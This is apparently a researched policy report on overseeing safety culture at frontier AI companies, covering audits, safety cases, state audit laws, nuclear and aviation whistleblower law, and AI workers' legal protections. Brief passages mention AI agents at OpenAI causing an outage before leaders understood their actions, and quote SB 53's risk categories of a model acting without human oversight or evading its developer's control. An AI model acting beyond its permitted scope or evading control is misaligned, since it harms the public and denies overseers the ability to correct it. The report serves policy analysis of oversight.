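Clear instructions matter more now that OpenAI has fired Tomek Korbak. He says the company fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but his account is disputed. An employee who reads about the case may still want written permission before she answers a reviewer's questions.

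Employees also sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not shared with their bosses, and Homewood and colleagues cite research on this. A reviewer who has earned some trust may therefore learn things that the company's leaders would be glad to know.

### Could an outside audit cover culture?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious proposal to include safety culture. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, because testing a model in isolation misses risks that come from the organisation around it. Auditors would see governance records, interview staff and learn how the company allocates its computing power. They would periodically assess slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth, and carry out extra reviews after a major release or a serious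 incident.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible. A company determined to mislead auditors about its culture might therefore succeed for now. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work from the proposal.

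It is less clear who would do the auditing. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm, from the big accountants to specialists in testing AI. The accountants know how to run a compliance review but know little about frontier AI, while the specialists know AI but have little compliance experience, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two. Their criteria cover technical knowledge, risk management, compliance experience, reputation and the handling of secrets, but not skill at studying organisations, which an auditor would need to assess culture. A joint team of accountants and AI testers might therefore conduct the interviews poorly even if it reviewed the records very well.

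Auditors also depend financially on the companies they assess. They want to keep large clients, and there are few large AI developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce this dependence, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction.

### Could a safety case cover it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that its model will not help anyone make a pathogen because a filter blocks dangerous requests. It might add that if the filter fails, the monitoring team will notice and shut off access within an hour. This second claim depends on how staff behave, because it assumes that a junior analyst would raise the alarm at three in the morning and that the manager on duty would shut off access to a profitable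 product on her word.

Once the company has written down that assumption, a regulator can demand evidence for it, such as the results of unannounced drills and how long the company took to respond to earlier alerts. OpenAI's record in the summer of 2026 would have been strong evidence against the assumption. This approach ties culture to a specific danger, so nobody has to decide whether the company's culture is healthy in general.

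The drawback is that the developer writes the argument and will naturally look for evidence that supports it. A reviewer would have to look for evidence against it, such as an alert that nobody answered.

### Do the new audit laws reach culture?

Among the new American audit laws, only the one in Illinois requires developers to commission an audit, which must be yearly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which covers safety frameworks and transparency. The law's whistleblower protections, including the anonymous reporting channel, are in a different section, so the auditor need not check whether the channel works or is used. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also reads the audit as limited to the framework section.

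The audit could still cover some aspects of safety culture. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment" of the senior people who carry them out. Empowerment is partly cultural, and an auditor cannot judge it from an organisation chart. She would want to know whether the head of safety has ever delayed a launch and, if so, what happened to him afterwards.

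The auditor could also check safety culture through the company's own framework. The law requires a developer to comply with its framework, so if the developer commits to an annual staff survey there, the auditor must check that the survey took place. But the developer decides whether to make that commitment, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

Illinois law gives the auditor access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit but does not mention interviews. The developer may prohibit the auditor from taking notes or copying documents. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, though the fee may not depend on the result and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The public will see a summary and a redacted report. A developer that fails to commission the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation.

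California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 instructs a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognising expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company needs an audit to develop or operate AI in the state. The incentive to get one is mainly legal, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

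AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. The final law also prohibits auditing firms from retaliating against their own whistleblowers, which could protect an employee who reports that the firm softened its findings to keep a client.

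SB 813 defines an audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems "implemented for an AI system or model" that a company needs to comply with state law. A reporting channel may fall outside that definition because it serves the whole company, and the staff's willingness to use it almost certainly falls outside it. California is regulating the quality of auditors before deciding what audits to require, if any. That order makes some sense, because a compulsory audit would achieve little without competent auditors.

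### How far does the comparison with older industries hold?

There is a good argument that AI companies resemble other dangerous organisations. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) examine disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They conclude that people typically knew about the hazards beforehand, but that social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. They find the same preconditions in the technology industry, including constant rush, badly aligned incentives and compliance for show. Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on catastrophes from hypothetical future AI, which is one of the main worries behind the frontier laws, so their support for examining organisations does not depend on that worry.

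The comparison is much weaker for measurement. The independent experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to only about 5–15 companies. With ten companies, a correlation between survey scores and safety would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The strongest correlation quoted earlier from the study of 63 American nuclear sites was 0.45. Even with perfect surveys of every frontier developer, a regulator could go years without learning whether better scores meant fewer accidents.

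However, a small industry costs little to inspect closely. American nuclear plants each have at least two resident inspectors, and placing two at each company would take 10 to 30 people.

AI also lacks an agreed operating standard. A nuclear inspector can check a pump's setup against written instructions, but AI developers write their own frameworks, often in vague terms. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. An inspector cannot identify a departure from such a statement. She can check a company's work against its internal test plans instead, but this shows only whether the company did what it planned, and the plans may be inadequate.

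An assessment of an AI company's culture could also be out of date before the regulator publishes it. Norway's regulator spent about a decade learning to use its culture rule, and an AI company may reorganise its safety teams several times in that period. The Code's drafters recommended reviewing the whole safety chapter about every two years, but an inspector might need to return after every major launch or reorganisation.

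Inspectors will also usually know less about the technology than the people they inspect. The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and the team implementing the whole Act to 200. They praised Britain's AI Security Institute for offering unusually high government pay to recruit experts from leading laboratories, and complained that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to track where the technology was heading. The Commission has since gained a panel of 60 independent scientists, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Inspectors will often need deep knowledge of machine learning to judge whether a manager was right to dismiss a warning, though not to establish when the warning reached the manager.

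Finally, many AI engineers could make a lot of money from a successful launch, whereas nuclear technicians don't get rich from restarting a reactor. The colleagues who would review the engineers' concerns could also gain. An inspector can check whether a safety researcher's bonus depends on release dates, which the Code's indicator on incentives seems to cover, but can do much less about the shares that almost everyone at the company owns.

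### Was management-based regulation made for this?

Management-based regulation suits industries, such as AI, where nobody can write one correct procedure. A company can revise its own plan for hearing and resolving concerns as its models change. The inspector checks whether the company follows its plan, which requires neither a large sample of companies nor an industry standard.

This answers the objections about statistics, standards and speed well. It is less convincing on expertise, because an inspector who cannot tell a serious concern from a trivial one may accept any polite reply. The FAA had far more experience with aircraft than any government has with frontier AI, and it still accepted a safety system at Boeing that many employees did not understand or trust. A management plan also does not change what staff stand to gain from a launch.

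A regulator could make parts of the plan compulsory so that it has to take less on trust. It could write the survey questions itself and require the company to publish its response to the results. It could also require a written answer to every safety concern within 30 days, and a senior manager's signature on any decision to cut planned testing. An inspector could prove a breach of any of these rules from the records. A company could obey them all and still have a poor culture, but after an accident its managers would find it much harder to claim that nobody had told them about the danger.

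## How does whistleblower protection work in hazardous industries, and how well?

American nuclear and aviation workers who lose their jobs after reporting a safety violation can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to rehire them and pay their lost wages. The worker only has to show that the report helped cause the dismissal. This rule is generous to workers, but in practice a claim can take more than a decade, and most of the people in a recent set of 30 case studies suffered retaliation. In the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission went beyond individual complaints and refused to let a plant restart until its owner had a plan to protect staff who raised concerns.

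### The parts of a protection statute

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers, and a law known as AIR21 protects aviation workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that receives whistleblower complaints, publishes both texts, in *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* and *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*.

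| Element | Nuclear (section 211) | Aviation (AIR21) |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Companies that hold or seek a nuclear licence, their contractors, the NRC, the Department of Energy and many of its contractors | Airlines, aircraft and parts manufacturers, and their contractors and suppliers |
| Subject of the report | An alleged violation of either of two nuclear laws | An alleged violation of aviation safety law or of an FAA rule or standard |
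| Who may receive it | The employer, Congress, or a federal or state proceeding | The employer or the federal government |
| Deadline for complaining of retaliation | 180 days | 90 days |
| What the worker can recover | Job, back pay and legal costs; compensation if the department decides to order it | Job, back pay, compensation and legal costs |
| If the department is slow | The worker can go to a federal court after a year | No such right |

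Both laws forbid the employer to fire the worker or to discriminate in pay or working conditions. They also protect some people who have not yet reported anything. An aviation worker has protection once her employer knows she is about to report. A nuclear worker may refuse to take part in an illegal practice, provided she has told her employer why it is illegal. Neither law lists journalists among the people a worker may tell.

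A worker can be mistaken about a violation and still be protected. Both statutes cover an "alleged" violation, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, is more explicit in protecting employees who report what they "reasonably believe" to be illegal. But the worker generally has to allege a violation. At Davis-Besse, where acid was eating through the reactor lid, a worker who was only uneasy about rust in the filters might have struggled to say which rule the company was breaking. The nuclear law also protects people who assist in actions "to carry out the purposes" of the act, but she would have needed a lawyer to argue that this covered raising her unease.

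Section 211 also requires the NRC to consider a reported hazard separately from the worker's employment complaint. The NRC may not delay acting on a serious hazard because the worker who reported it has a complaint pending. If she loses her complaint, the NRC may not treat that as evidence that there was no hazard. This is sensible because an engineer who is mistaken about why she was fired can still be right about a faulty valve.

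The NRC also restricts what employers can put in contracts. Its rule for companies that transport radioactive material, reproduced in FindLaw's *Employee protection*, bans any agreement that would discourage an employee from giving information to the NRC or to the employer. The ban includes agreements that settle a retaliation complaint. Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI made departing staff ask its permission before they spoke to the regulator. A rule like the NRC's would prohibit that requirement.

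### One layoff, step by step

Suppose a technician at a nuclear plant tells her manager on 3 March that a colleague has signed for valve inspections he never carried out. On 20 March the manager gives her 11 points out of 20 in her annual appraisal, down from 15 the year before, and comments that she "goes looking for trouble". On 14 April the company lays off every technician who scored below 13.

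She has until 11 October to complain, while an airline mechanic laid off on the same day would have until 13 July. The law covers her report because she told her employer about an alleged violation, and it also covers layoffs.

Next she must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the layoff, though it need not have been the main reason. Her manager knew about the report, wrote the appraisal 17 days later and apparently alluded to it. If the judge concludes that she lost three points because of the report, then it contributed to the layoff, because she would otherwise have scored 14 and kept her job.

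The company must now show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have laid her off anyway, which is a much higher standard than the one she had to meet. It might argue that she had missed two compulsory training courses and would have scored 12 whatever she had reported. If the judge is only about 60% sure that this is true, the company loses. It could win by producing attendance records from February and showing that it marked down everyone else who missed the same courses.

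The two standards of proof matter because the company holds most of the evidence. If the manager had left the comment box empty, the technician would have had little evidence except the dates. The law therefore lets her win on fairly weak evidence unless the company can answer with strong evidence.

If the worker wins, the department must order the company to reinstate her. Under the aviation law, reinstatement can come before the case is over. Once investigators find reasonable cause to believe the complaint, they issue a preliminary order, and the employer must take her back even if it objects and asks for a hearing.

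### Murray v. UBS

The Supreme Court considered this test in a case against the bank UBS. Trevor Murray wrote research for its clients on bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and securities rules required him to certify that his reports were independent. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to make the reports more helpful to their business. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the supervisor told him not to alienate the desk. The supervisor later recommended removing him, despite having recently given him a strong review. UBS fired Murray about a month after his second report.

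Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which uses the burden of proof from AIR21, so any ruling on that burden also affects aircraft mechanics. A jury awarded him $903,300. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray needed to prove "retaliatory intent".

In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the statute does not require retaliatory intent, which it understood to mean something like animus. An employer that treats a worker worse because of a protected report has discriminated against him, even if it bears him no ill will. The Court added that Congress had shifted the burden of proof because intent is so hard to establish. UBS had warned that innocent employers would be liable for ordinary personnel decisions. The Court answered that an innocent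 employer can show it would have treated an otherwise identical employee the same way if he had reported nothing.

The ruling would help the technician if her manager liked her and sincerely thought a less anxious person would suit the team better, because she would not have to prove that he wanted to punish her. She would still have to show that the report was a reason for the layoff, a point Justice Samuel Alito stressed in a separate opinion, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

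In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit threw out the verdict for Murray again, by two votes to one and on a different ground. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The majority held that a report must actually help cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that consults its lawyers before dismissing a whistleblower. The whistleblowing then affects how the dismissal comes about, but may not be a reason for it.

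The example is fair, but an employer in that position could already escape liability by proving that it would have fired the person anyway. The narrower definition mainly spares employers from proving this to the higher standard. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), Murray's lawyers counted eight other federal appeals courts that use the broader definition. SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025. A worker's chances may therefore depend on where she brings her claim.

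The second reversal meant that UBS did not have to pay the award or a further $1.77 million for Murray's legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Those bills were almost twice the award.

When the Supreme Court declined to revive Murray's jury award, almost 14 years after UBS fired him, he had changed the law in favour of whistleblowers but was left without an award. *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports that his lawyer said they had first tried the case eight years earlier and were still just as dedicated to it.

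### Why success rates are hard to read

One long case cannot show how the typical complaint ends. A success rate would not settle the matter either, because the rate depends on which complaints are included and which outcomes count as successes. Suppose the Labor Department closes 100 complaints in a year. It dismisses 35 because they came too late or fell outside the statute, and 25 end in a settlement. It decides the other 40 on their merits and upholds five. The success rate is 5% of all complaints, or 12.5% of those decided on their merits. If settlements count as successes, it is 30% of all complaints.

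These figures don't show how many of the 100 workers had really suffered retaliation. A low rate could mean that most complaints were weak, that overworked investigators accepted the employer's account, or that employers settled the strong cases and fought the rest. Settlements are ambiguous too, since one worker may get her job back while another accepts a month's pay because she can't afford to wait. The figures also leave out people who were too frightened to complain.

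An independent team could learn more by reinvestigating a random sample of the rejected complaints. If the team would have upheld a third of them, the department is failing workers, but if it would have upheld almost none, the department's low rate of upholding complaints is probably justified.

### What happened to thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happened to whistleblowers. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports them. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. For each case, the researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing.

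The study gives a range where the facts could not be established. It found retaliation in 57% of the cases if none of the unclear ones involved it, and in 67% if all of them did. Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and 27–37% suffered harassment. Four received death threats, including one who had reported a nuclear company and one who had reported a maker of aircraft engines.

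Speaking out damaged the careers of 43–57% of the whistleblowers, made little or no difference to 23–40%, and helped 17–30%. Those it helped include Erin Brockovich, who exposed pollution by a Californian utility and received $2.5 million from the settlement.

These percentages can't be generalized to all whistleblowers, because the 30 in the sample are all well known and all eventually got a response. This selection could bias the retaliation rate in either direction. Famous cases may involve more retaliation than usual, since a dismissal makes a better news story, but the lists would also leave out employees whose companies silenced them early on. Even if the sample were fair, it is so small that the true rate could be anywhere between about 39% and 73%.

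Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits and note that some of their patterns match other research. They cite a study by Kesselheim and colleagues of 26 people who had reported pharmaceutical companies. Half described stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia, which a reinstatement order cannot undo.

### Millstone: when the regulator acts on the whole workplace

A retaliation complaint deals with one worker and one employer's decision, but the NRC concluded that the problem at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut was much bigger.

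Northeast Nuclear Energy Company shut down Millstone's three reactors between November 1995 and March 1996, one for refuelling and the others over faults in safety equipment. In December 1995 NRC staff began reviewing how the company and the NRC had handled employees' concerns over the previous ten years. The reviewers found that workers had taken an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, a sign that they did not trust the company to deal with their concerns. Employees also believed that the company had not properly disciplined managers who retaliated.

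The company's own studies had been reaching similar conclusions since 1991, and one in January 1996 found that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns. The NRC had confirmed many of the workers' allegations and penalised the company for violations, but little had changed.

On 24 October 1996 the NRC ordered the company not to restart any reactor until it had written and begun to carry out a plan for resolving staff concerns and preventing retaliation, and had hired an independent organisation, approved by the NRC, to oversee the plan. The order, NRC's *EA-96-439* (1996), gave the overseers free access to the site and required them to survey employees and investigate claims of harassment. They had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least every quarter, so that managers could not soften the findings first. The company had to answer every recommendation.

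Frightened workers could also bring safety concerns to the overseers, who were to encourage them to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. If a worker refused both, the overseers had to pass the concern to the NRC themselves and limit who learned the worker's name.

In April 1997 the NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants to provide the independent oversight its order required. The firm's staff interviewed Millstone employees that summer and again in February 1998, and judged the company against 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. Exactly 18 months after the order, the NRC's staff told the commissioners that the company had met the order's conditions for restarting one reactor (Callan, 1998, *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*). The NRC's staff expected the oversight to continue for at least six months after the restart. In January 1999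 they sent the commissioners a paper on closing the order (Travers, 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*).

The NRC had unusual leverage at Millstone because the reactors were already shut down for technical reasons, and since June 1996 the company had needed the commissioners' permission to restart them. Every month of delay cost the company money. The order also cited a May 1996 policy statement on workers' freedom to raise concerns. The statement was not binding, but it meant that the NRC already had a published description of the workplace it wanted when it wrote the binding order.

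The evidence that the order worked is encouraging but limited. NRC staff found that the company was resolving concerns promptly and protecting the identities of those who raised them. But the staff relied considerably on Little Harbor's findings, and the company had written the four success criteria itself. The company also had a strong incentive to behave well under oversight because it needed permission to restart the plant. A harder test would be whether workers still felt free to raise concerns several years after the overseers had left.

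### What makes people report

Protection is of little use if people stay silent. Of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, at least 87% seem to have acted partly on moral grounds, and at least a third also held a grudge. The researchers inferred these motives from published sources, though they compared several points of view to try to guard against flattering accounts. A law against retaliation addresses the fear of retaliation, which at least 43% of the whistleblowers had, but not the doubt that anyone would act on their reports, which at least 40% had.

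Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. Beri and Baker note that an earlier study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips found the same shift from internal to external reporting. This suggests that companies often get the first chance to fix a problem and fail to take it. The sample exaggerates this pattern, though, because a concern that a company resolves quickly seldom becomes a famous case.

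Millstone's 42 allegations a year to the NRC were a bad sign because staff were bypassing the company. If there had been none, the NRC would still have needed to interview staff to find out whether they trusted the internal channel or were too scared to report concerns through any channel.

### Do cash rewards attract false reports?

Section 211 and AIR21 at best restore what a worker lost by reporting, and neither pays her a reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty that results from their information. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, with a higher percentage if the penalties are small.

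Beri and Baker's own cases provide little evidence about rewards, because only four of the 30 people used an official procedure that could have paid them. They rely instead on Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. Experiments can isolate the effect of money, but the participants do not risk their careers. Beri and Baker also cite the SEC's reward programme, which recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. That total does not show how much the SEC would have recovered without paying for tips.

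Critics worry that financial rewards will displace moral motives for reporting, and Wallmeier found conflicting evidence. In the study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, everyone had filed a type of lawsuit that gives successful claimants 15–25% of the money recovered, yet they named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. People have an obvious reason to describe themselves that way, but the result at least suggests that moral motives can coexist with a financial reward.

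The more serious objection is that rewards attract weak or malicious claims. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips. The other tips were not necessarily false, since an honest tip can still lead nowhere. But critics say the SEC has only 30 to 50people to read them all. At the 2024 volume, each would have to handle at least 500 tips a year.

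Beri and Baker, drawing on work by the economist Givati, argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. Suppose the fine for skipping a safety test is $10 million, and someone reports every company to the regulator for skipping it. If a true tip leads to a fine 40% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, skipping the test raises a company's expected fine from $0.2 million to $4 million. A company that would save $2 million by skipping the test then has a good reason to run it. But if false tips succeed 30% of the time, a company that runs the test already expects to lose $3 million, and skipping it adds only $1 million, which is less than the $2 million it would save.

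A regulator can therefore tolerate many bad tips if it investigates carefully, but even a few can lead it to do harm if it doesn't. A whistleblower's malice is a poor guide to whether a tip is bad. At least ten of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied held grudges but had still exposed real wrongdoing.

The existing statutes deal with weak retaliation complaints mainly by screening them. The Labor Department must dismiss a complaint without investigating unless the worker presents evidence that their report contributed to the employer's action against them. AIR21 also lets the department order a worker who files a frivolous or bad-faith complaint to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, but that amount is unlikely to deter anyone with a serious grudge.

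Another weakness of rewards based on penalties is that they pay nothing for reporting a near miss that broke no rule, which may be the most useful kind of safety report. Rewards are also small when penalties are small. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, a little over half of what the median Anthropic engineer earns in a year. A regulator that wanted to hear about near misses would do better to pay a fixed sum for information that leads a company to fix a serious danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

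## Which AI employees does the law protect today, and for which disclosures?

American law protects most AI company employees who report that their employer has broken the law, but far fewer who report a danger that breaks no law. In January 2026, California's SB 53 closed part of this gap for staff who work on the most serious risks. New York and Illinois protect more workers and a wider range of warnings. A bipartisan Senate bill would extend similar protection nationwide but was still pending in November 2026.

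In another version of the earlier example, the company whose model gave usable help with a dangerous pathogen in one of forty trials plans to publish the result accurately and release the model anyway. Under its safety framework, the company only "may consider" a delay, so the release breaks no American law. An engineer on the testing team believes the model could help someone start a deadly outbreak and wants to warn the authorities. A colleague who maintains the company's servers and a biologist who helped run the tests as a self-employed contractor also want to warn them.

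The table shows which of them would have legal protection for that warning, assuming each law applied where they worked.

| Law | Testing engineer | Server engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | No | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | If the release seems to breach the AI Act | Same | Same |
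| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (Senate bill) | Probably | Probably | Probably |

### Dangers that break no law

Section 1102.5 forbids California employers to retaliate against employees who report, either to a government agency or inside the company, what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of any federal, state or local law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide written while SB 53 was still before the legislature, describes this as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. According to the guide, the main gap is that the section does not cover reports of dangerous but legal conduct. For example, if tests show that a model can help someone make biological weapons and the company releases it anyway, an employee who tells the government is not protected unless the release breaks some law.

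SB 53 has since narrowed this gap by making more conduct illegal. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large frontier developer must comply with its own framework. Under section 1102.5, any employee can report a breach of these duties. If the company had left the failed trial out of its published summary, the server engineer could have reported the omission.

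He could also have reported the release itself if the developer had promised in its framework never to release a model that gives usable help with a pathogen. Because the framework uses only the words "may consider", he has no violation to report. A vague framework therefore leaves staff with less that they can safely report.

An employee can also sue if her dismissal violated a clearly established public policy. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that this doctrine gives AI workers in California significant rights. But as LawAI points out, even a lawyer often can't predict whether a court will apply it. California's courts also expect the policy to come from a constitution, statute or regulation, which is a problem for someone warning about a danger that isn't illegal.

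### What SB 53 gives the testing engineer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is clearer, at least for the testing engineer. It protects any "covered employee" of a frontier developer, meaning one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", as she is.

She must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's rules on frontier models or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. In the second case the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

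- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The pathogen fits the first description. The engineer doesn't have to prove that anyone will die, or wait until someone has. The company could best reply that the model only repeated information from published papers, because SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. She would be wise to keep a record of what the model added to the published information.

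Many serious dangers fall outside SB 53's definition. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides excellent instructions for attacks with conventional explosives. Such attacks could kill hundreds of people, but the definition does not list them. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin objects that such activity can be very dangerous and cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

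A recent dismissal at OpenAI shows another kind of concern that the definition can leave out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whoever is right, a threat to children is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53 unless it could also cause harm on the scale the law requires, in one of the three ways it lists.

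Luskin also says that SB 53 departs from standard whistleblower law by demanding more than a good-faith belief. This criticism seems overstated, because SB 53's standard, "reasonable cause to believe", is close to the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which she holds up as a model. SB 53 is instead unusual in how severe the danger must be.

### Whom she may tell, and what happens next

The engineer may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin asks whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, which matters because a court might decide that one does not. She also complains that the law does not specify whether it means the Attorney General of California or of the United States, but this makes little difference because the U.S. Attorney General is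 a federal authority anyway.

The list surprisingly omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies send their incident reports there. It also omits outside evaluators such as METR, so SB 53 would not protect a safety researcher for what he told METR, even if talking to METR was part of his job.

The engineer could start with the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide. She needs only a good-faith belief to use it, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with a sincere but poorly founded worry may therefore use the channel and have no protection under SB 53 if her manager works out who she is. The legislature could fix this by extending the good-faith standard to retaliation protection.

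If the company fires her, SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test from the aviation law. It also lets her seek relief quickly, which could be more valuable than a favourable burden of proof. She can ask a court for a temporary order, for example to keep her job while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe the company violated the law. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal by the company does not suspend the order.

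SB 53 is much vaguer about what the engineer would receive if she won. It allows a court to award her legal fees but does not mention back pay or compensation, and Luskin expects long disputes over what else she could recover. She can also seek remedies under other California laws, which may fill some of the gaps. SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million does not apply to retaliation.

The Attorney General may pass the engineer's report to the governor, the legislature, federal officials or state agencies, after strongly considering any risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The report is exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the Attorney General must also publish an anonymised annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. But SB 53 does not require anyone in government to investigate or reply to the engineer's warning, and gives no official the power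 to stop a release that breaks no law.

### Did the legislature weaken the bill?

LawAI reviewed an earlier draft of SB 53. The final law is stronger than that draft in several respects and much weaker in one.

| Provision | Earlier draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees, contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
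| Deaths or serious injuries at stake | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Breaches they may report | False or misleading statements about managing critical risk | Any violation of SB 53's rules on frontier models |
| Restrictions the company may not impose | Rules, regulations and policies | Rules, regulations, policies and contracts |

LawAI had described the range of people the draft covered as close to ideal and liked this feature most, but the legislature removed it. Luskin fears that the final law's limits will deter employees with reasonable concerns and lead courts to dismiss many valid claims. She credits the law with requiring an internal channel and making companies tell employees about their rights.

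Supporters of a narrow law can argue that safety staff are best able to judge whether a test result is alarming, and that every additional person with a right to disclose is another possible leak. They can also argue that a narrow law meets less political opposition. LawAI thought the draft had clearly been written to minimise controversy, and some prominent opponents of SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, approved of the draft.

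A more ambitious bill might have failed, as Utah's HB 286 did in 2026. That bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue and required safety plans and incident reporting. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The argument about leaks is the weaker of the two. SB 53 already limits who may receive reports, so California could protect every worker and still guard secrets.

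### The server engineer and the contractor

The server engineer's protection under SB 53 depends on how a court would describe his job. A security engineer who guards the model's weights probably qualifies, because the theft of weights is a critical safety incident if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The server engineer might argue that he also manages such risks because he keeps test environments isolated from the internet, but he would have to risk his job before finding out whether a court agreed.

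Engineers outside the safety team are sometimes the first to notice a problem. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, AI agents caused an outage before the company's leaders understood what the agents were doing. An engineer who investigates such an outage may learn more about a model's behaviour than a safety team member who reads a summary a week later.

SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect employees, so neither law gives the biologist, a contractor, a claim if the company declines to renew her contract after her warning. Luskin notes that SB 53 also leaves out consultants and external auditors. A company could therefore reduce the number of protected people by outsourcing its most sensitive tests, even if it did so only to save money.

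### New York and Illinois

The server engineer would have more protection in the company's New York office. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects a worker who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal. It applies to every industry, sets no minimum number of deaths, and covers former employees and individual contractors.

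Before going to a public body, the worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and will not act. Since the company in the example has already decided to release the model, any of the three workers could probably go straight to a public body.

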